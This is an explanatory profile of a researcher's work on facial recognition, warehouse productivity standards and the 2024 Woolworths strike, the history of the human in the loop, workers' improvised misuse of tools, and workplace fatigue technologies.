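Stanford University Press lists the team's book, *Facial Recognition in Everyday Life*, for publication on 19 January 2027. O'Neill is one of its six authors, along with Andrejevic and Pat O'Malley, an honorary professor at ANU. According to the publisher's description, much of the critical work on facial recognition is about bias and accuracy. The book examines what happens to anonymity in public places once cameras can recognise people reliably.

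They start from the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates behave because a guard might be watching at any moment. The design relies mostly on this uncertainty because the guard cannot watch everyone at once. The researchers argue that "smart" cameras remove that limit, and that society is becoming "post-panoptic", with people actually watched all the time.

Constant observation makes "pattern-of-life" analysis possible. Selwyn and colleagues explain that a network of cameras can track everyone in view and identify which movements tend to come before a purchase, a fight or a crime. This requires recognising the same person again but not knowing their name, so a law that only stopped shops from matching faces to names would not prevent it. Camera owners could use the patterns to adjust prices, advertisements or access for each person. Selwyn and colleagues also expect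 machines to replace more of people's dealings with each other, which they call a "social recession".

The emphasis on success is sensible, because objections based only on errors weaken as the software improves, and the handbook chapter reports that US government tests found accuracy above 99% by 2018. But the book also covers attempts to predict career success or criminality from a face. Inaccuracy is still the best objection to those, since the team itself regards such inferences as baseless. "Social recession" will be harder to attribute to facial recognition, because self-service checkouts and online shopping were replacing conversations with shop staff well before cameras could recognise the customers.

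### Uses that people support

Some uses of facial recognition are hard to object to. Selwyn and colleagues mention finding missing children, identifying victims of child sexual abuse, and helping people who have lost their documents in a disaster. Even Stark concedes that the technology might help people with impaired vision. During the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, activists in Portland built their own system to identify violent police officers. The team expects such uses to remain exceptions, because large organisations own most of the cameras and databases.

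The project's national survey found that Australians judge the technology largely by its purpose. O'Neill, who had moved to Deakin by then, co-wrote the report, *Australian public attitudes to facial recognition technology*, with Smith, O'Malley, Andrejevic, Selwyn and Gu. The team surveyed 2,006 adults in April and May 2024. The figures below come from Monash University's *New survey finds only a quarter of Australians understand facial recognition technology* and from Andrejevic.

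| Use of facial recognition | Support |
| --- | --- |
| Identifying the bodies of victims of disaster or war | 80% |
| Identifying criminal suspects | 75% |
| Checking age for online gambling | 61% |
| Giving access to government services | 57% |
| Checking age for online pornography | 51% |
| Tracking workers' location and productivity | 16% |
| Tracking and targeting shoppers | 15% |

Andrejevic concluded that Australians are more comfortable with one-to-one matching, but the figures do not really match this conclusion. Finding an unknown suspect, a one-to-many use, has far more support than access to government services, his example of a one-to-one use. People seem to care more about who uses the technology and why than about how many faces it searches. Support is also different from trust. Government News' *Most support government use of facial recognition* adds that less than half of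 respondents trusted government departments with the technology.

Almost three-quarters of respondents said they knew little about facial recognition, and only one in 20 claimed to know a lot, so many of these opinions could change with the wording of a question. Their views on disclosure were firmer, with 90% wanting to know when and where someone was using the technology on them and to have the chance to consent. The report recommends a national register where organisations would have to disclose and justify each use, a register of complaints, independent testing, and opt-in consent before anyone reuses personal data.

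Biometric Update's *Australian Retail Council says shoppers in favor of facial recognition*, from February 2026, reports a later survey by retailers, in which 86% of more than 2,000 voters thought the technology would help police identify and prosecute offenders. This is compatible with the Monash and ANU result because the retailers asked about crime and the researchers asked about tracking and targeting shoppers, although a shop could use the same cameras for both purposes.

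The Australian privacy regulator ruled in 2024 that the hardware chain Bunnings had breached privacy principles by using facial recognition to combat theft. On appeal, Bunnings won the right to keep its system, provided it fixes its privacy policy and customer notices.

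## Automated work and the human in the loop

Few people in the Monash team's survey supported using facial recognition to track workers. Supermarket companies have closely timed their warehouse workers with much simpler equipment since about 1990, and O'Neill has studied how the practice began in Australia.

### Engineered standards in Australian warehouses

O'Neill wrote his main article on the subject, *When algorithmic management was new* (2025), with Kelly, Goldenfein, Phan and Jathan Sadowski, a Monash researcher who writes about technology and capitalism. They argue that "engineered standards", which entered the Australian grocery industry in the late 1980s and early 1990s, made it possible for algorithmic management (the use of software to direct, time and assess workers) to flourish there later.

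An engineered standard is the time management allows for a task, based on a time-and-motion study. An engineer times each movement in a job, such as walking to a shelf or lifting a carton, and adds up the times. Software can then calculate an allowed time for each order and compare it with the time the worker took. A picker (a worker who collects the goods for an order) who takes 25 minutes over an order with a 20-minute allowance has worked at 80% of the standard.

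American consultants developed the computerised version for grocery warehouses in the late 1970s and 1980s. Mizon (1995), in *Woolworths workers strike against speed-ups*, described how it worked at Woolworths, one of Australia's two largest supermarket chains. Workers logged on to a computer to receive a job with an expected completion time, then logged on again to record the result and get the next job. Managers counselled anyone who was consistently outside a 10% margin over a week, and dismissed those who stayed outside it. Mizon also claimed that the computers in Melbourne kept shortening the allowed times to find the fastest possible pace. He was writing in support of the strikers for the left-wing newspaper Green Left, so that claim needs more caution than his description of the routine, which agrees with other accounts.

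O'Neill and his co-authors call the arrival of engineered standards a decisive "break" in Australian logistics, which in their view brought new technology, a new style of management and a new way of talking about work. They connect it to the Accord, a 1983 agreement in which unions moderated their wage claims in return for social benefits from a Labor government. The Accord was corporatist: the government and organised interests such as unions settled large economic questions together. O'Neill and his co-authors argue that this system was in crisis by the late 1980s and that engineered standards were a response. Bargaining was also moving from whole industries to single workplaces, which gave employers more room to set the terms of work.

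Unions in most states resisted little, but the New South Wales branch of the National Union of Workers refused the standards. After violent confrontations at several warehouses, the state government set up an inquiry in late 1994. The state's safety agency, WorkCover, had already audited Woolworths' warehouse at Yennora in Sydney and found that the standards did not account for differences between workers. In March 1996 the Industrial Commission, which ran the inquiry, decided against a ban. It accepted that employers could time workers and set targets, provided the standards were fair and safe and allowed for human variability. It recommended consultation and regular audits but set no timetable for either.

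The commission later became less patient with the union. In 2000 it upheld the dismissal of two union delegates who had repeatedly missed the standards at Davids, another grocery company. The judge wrote that workers had long ago fought and lost the battle over engineered standards.

By then, a technique that had caused violent strikes was an ordinary condition of employment, which supports the idea of a break. The Accord is only a partly convincing explanation. American companies adopted the same systems without any Accord, and Australian supermarkets had an obvious reason to want them because they competed on price. The crisis of the Accord better helps explain why the unions and tribunals did so little to stop the systems. Even their response was not a complete change, because Australian tribunals had long treated the organisation of work as mostly a matter for managers.

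The article appeared in the special issue that grew out of O'Neill and Kelly's workshop. The two edited the issue with Tom Barnes of the Australian Catholic University. According to ADM+S's *New research highlights shifting realities of logistical labour in a globalised world* (2025), the issue builds on a project about precarious warehouse work that O'Neill led in 2023. Its ten articles cover five continents. For example, Brett Neilson and Ned Rossiter write about the location of warehouses in Malaysia, and Zoe Horn and Michael Richardson write about "digital twins", software simulations that companies use to plan their operations.

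In the introduction to *New worlds of logistical labour*, Barnes, O'Neill and Kelly (2025) accept that "despotic" management is widespread in logistics but object to the assumption that the work is the same everywhere. They treat New South Wales as a mixed case. Before the inquiry, the union had kept the standards out of two of the four big grocery companies but could not keep them out permanently.

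### The Woolworths dispute of 2024

Around the beginning of 2024, Woolworths started to enforce its standards more strictly. Kelly explained the new policy, the Coaching and Productivity Framework, in an article for The Conversation that also ran as InDaily's *Why Woolworths warehouse workers can’t sleep at night* (2024). A rate of 100%, previously an unenforced goal, became a requirement. A worker who fell below it could enter a 12-week programme in which a manager followed them and compared their movements with a checklist. If they still fell short, they could lose their job. The Framework was to apply at 15 distribution centres with about 8,000 permanent workers.

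Kelly calls this a sharp break with earlier practice. But by Mizon's account, Woolworths was already counselling and dismissing slow workers in 1995, and the Framework mainly took away their 10% margin. Managers may also have stopped disciplining slow workers between 1995 and the Framework's introduction. The judge in the dismissal case said managers at Davids had rarely done so, because they feared a strike.

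Pam's *‘Stop all time wasting’* (2024) reposted part of a Guardian report about "Tim", a picker over 60 who had worked at Woolworths for more than a decade. He received instructions through a headset and saw a percentage score on a screen when he clocked off. Tim raised his score from over 80% to 100%, and said he injured himself working faster. He complained that the standard was an average between him and a 20-year-old who went to the gym every day. WorkCover had made much the same criticism at Yennora thirty years earlier.

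Primary Connect, the company's logistics arm, defended the Framework in The New Daily's *Woolworths workers strike over wages and ‘stopwatch’ system* (2024). It said safety was "an inherent component". The standard was the time a person of reasonable skill, making a reasonable effort, should take to do a task at a safe pace they could keep up for a whole shift. The company also told Kelly that it made exemptions for pregnancy, disability and injury, and said the Framework allowed for rest breaks and unavoidable delays.

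If those allowances worked as described, the standard may have been a fair estimate of what an ordinary worker can do. But that would make it more suitable as an average than as a minimum, because about half of any workforce is slower than its typical member, and even a typical worker has bad days. The workers could not easily check the estimate, since Kelly found that they did not know what a rate of 100% meant in practice and thought that it changed from one department to another. However, Kelly works with the United Workers Union, which represented the strikers, and she heard mainly from people with complaints.

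O'Neill played a smaller part in the public debate than Kelly and the union, who made the detailed criticisms of the Framework. Campbell wrote in March 2025 that O'Neill had commented publicly on automation and surveillance in warehouses, and ADM+S lists The Guardian, The Conversation and Channel 10's *The Project* among the outlets that have carried his comments on workplace surveillance.

More than 1,500 workers at four warehouses went on strike in November 2024, demanding higher pay and an end to the Framework. The strike lasted 17 days, left thousands of shelves empty and cost Woolworths at least A$50 million, according to The New Daily's *Woolies nabs union deal to end warehouse strike* (2024). The day before the settlement, the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, found that the union had bargained unfairly and described its picket lines as unlawful. The union nevertheless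 announced a victory, saying that Woolworths would no longer discipline workers for how fast they could work.

The deal's text is narrower than that. In the Fair Work Commission's *Melbourne South Regional Distribution Centre Enterprise Agreement 2024* (2024), which covers a warehouse in Dandenong South, the company agrees not to discipline anyone "solely" for missing the engineered standard, provided they are working to the "best of their ability". That includes following the trained method, making a reasonable effort and "minimising excessive gaps". The protection does not cover workers on probation or apply when managers assess whether someone can meet the inherent requirements of the job.

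So the company can still time its workers and use a low score as part of a case against them. The workers gained the right to have a manager consider how they worked as well as how fast, and they can take a dispute to the commission. That could make a real difference to someone like Tim. It had a partial precedent in a 1999 agreement, in which the supermarket chain Franklins promised not to dismiss anyone merely for missing its standards.

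### From the control circuit to European law

At Dandenong South, a manager must now use judgement before a worker's score can lead to punishment, which makes the manager a human in the loop. O'Neill spoke about the history of this role at Berkeley and again at a University of Melbourne conference in December 2023. In *Inventing the Human-in-the-Loop*, O'Neill (2023) traces it from cybernetics through ergonomics to European law.

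Cybernetics is the study of control through feedback, and its early diagrams included a "man-in-the-middle", a person who was the part of the system that turned errors into corrections. A gunner, for example, could see how far off target the gun was pointing, turn a handle and look again.

Researchers in ergonomics and human factors, who study how people work with equipment, then asked which tasks to give to people rather than machines. In the early 1950s, the psychologist Paul Fitts compared what humans and machines each do better. As machines took over more routine work, people increasingly had the job of watching them.

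European lawyers also gave the human in the loop a role that O'Neill describes as a "brake" on runaway automation, especially in welfare services. The European Union's data protection law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. The EU's AI Act of 2024, passed after O'Neill's talk, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems.

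This history helps explain why the role is hard to do well. The gunner only had to reduce an error he could see, but a welfare official has to notice when a confident-looking decision is wrong and be willing to overrule it. In practice, an official who sees only a recommendation and an approve button, with a hundred more cases waiting, is much closer to the gunner.

### Catachresis, or the useful misuse of a tool

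In 2022, Phan, O'Neill and Sokol criticised the idea of an irreplaceable human who catches a machine's failures. In the 2023 talk, O'Neill looked for something more useful in that idea and proposed catachresis. In the study of language, catachresis means using a word outside its accepted meaning, such as the "leg" of a table. French-language researchers who study work borrowed the term for using a tool in a way its designers did not intend, as when a mechanic hits a nail with a spanner. O'Neill notes that such misuse may get workers past an unforeseen obstacle, or show their ingenuity in reimagining the work.

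In a hypothetical warehouse case, a picker hears through the headset that the next item is in aisle 12, but a spilled pallet is blocking the way. The picker can report an item as missing, but the software has no option for a blocked aisle. If the picker waits, the clock keeps running. So the picker reports the item as missing, moves on to the next one and comes back after someone has cleared the aisle.

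The designers would call this a false entry, and it could do some damage, such as making the company reorder goods it already has. It also keeps the order moving. A manager who asked about it would learn that the software has no option for blocked aisles, and might add one. Another manager might discipline the picker, or install a camera to check whether items are really missing. O'Neill's history of body sensors contains many reactions like the second manager's.

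The concept is valuable because it draws attention to what people do inside an automated system, not just the official role that a law or diagram gives them. An official who marks a benefit claim as "awaiting documents" to delay an automatic refusal is overseeing the system in a way that no rule provides for. But misuse can also harm the people who do it. Kelly heard from warehouse workers who departed from the designers' plan by skipping breaks and ignoring safety measures to reach their targets.

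O'Neill connects catachresis to post-structuralism, a movement in philosophy and literary theory which argued that no word has a fully fixed meaning, so all language involves some misuse. He suggests that this makes catachresis newly relevant as large language models enter government and industry. This connection is looser than the rest of his argument, because it is much harder to tell what would count as misusing a language model, which accepts almost any request, than a missing-item report, which has one intended use. O'Neill does not seem to have published a full version of the talk, which might address this.

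### Who gets the blame, and who gets to repair

The picker's false entry creates another problem, because the stock record would now show a human mistake. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019), then a researcher at the Data & Society institute in New York, studied what happens to people in this position after a serious accident. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of a technological system the operator had little control over.

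One of her cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the critical water level, and the operators relied on a misleading reading from elsewhere. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although the plant's managers had known for weeks about a clogged pipe and had kept the reactor running.

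Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to accounts that leave out the designers, managers and regulators. She is mostly concerned with responsibility after a failure, while O'Neill's talk is about what people can do with a system as they work in it. If both are right, improvising is risky for workers, because an unplanned fix may keep the system running for months without anyone noticing, and the worker may then be blamed when it goes wrong.

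O'Neill's Fulbright host has a more hopeful view of failure. In *Oops?*, Ananny and Hudson (2025) introduce a collection of short essays on errors in systems of people and machines. They argue that an error can reveal who has the power to diagnose a breakdown, repair it and assign responsibility. Following the scholar Steven Jackson, they add that complex systems work only because people constantly maintain them. They also warn against celebrating failure as a chance to learn, because some people suffer far more from it than others.

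Some essays in the collection question whether "error" is always the right word. Eugene Jang writes about healthcare companies that knowingly use faulty decision software for financial gain, which looks more like exploiting a loophole. The same doubt could apply in a warehouse. A score that doesn't account for a blocked aisle may be an oversight, but a manager who knows about it and likes the extra pressure on workers has little reason to fix it.

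O'Neill went to Los Angeles to study errors of this kind and how people oversee the systems that make them, but he does not appear to have published any results yet. He has kept working on the theme since. In a 2026 call for papers, *CFP for Error! workshop closing this Friday 10 April*, he invited researchers to consider error as "a productive friction" that helps them understand how technologies and techniques interact.

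### Fatigue, 2026–2029

One dispute at Woolworths was over how tired a worker may reasonably become. The company said that people could keep up its pace for a whole shift, while the union said the standards did not properly account for fatigue. Amar had tried to settle the same question with his breathing apparatus. In *A Cultural History of Workplace Fatigue*, O'Neill and Stephens are now studying how past and present ideas about tiredness affect the design and use of technologies for managing it.

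These technologies include cameras that watch a machine operator's eyelids and software that predicts tiredness from a roster. According to the University of Queensland, the project combines historical research with focus groups and consultation with interested parties. It will examine how automated fatigue management affects different users and recommend ways to make it fairer. The researchers also plan to work with others to develop models for product design that reduce the risk of automated discrimination. For instance, an eyelid camera tested on too narrow a range of faces could wrongly flag some alert workers as sleepy.

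Stephens, the project's researcher at Queensland, also belongs to the university's digital health centre. The published outline does not specify how she and O'Neill divide the work.

The plan to improve products departs from O'Neill's thesis. A fairer eyelid camera would spare some workers false alarms, but it would also give employers a better reason to install it everywhere. The focus groups could help if the researchers ask workers whether they want a more accurate camera at all, or would prefer a slower pace and longer breaks.
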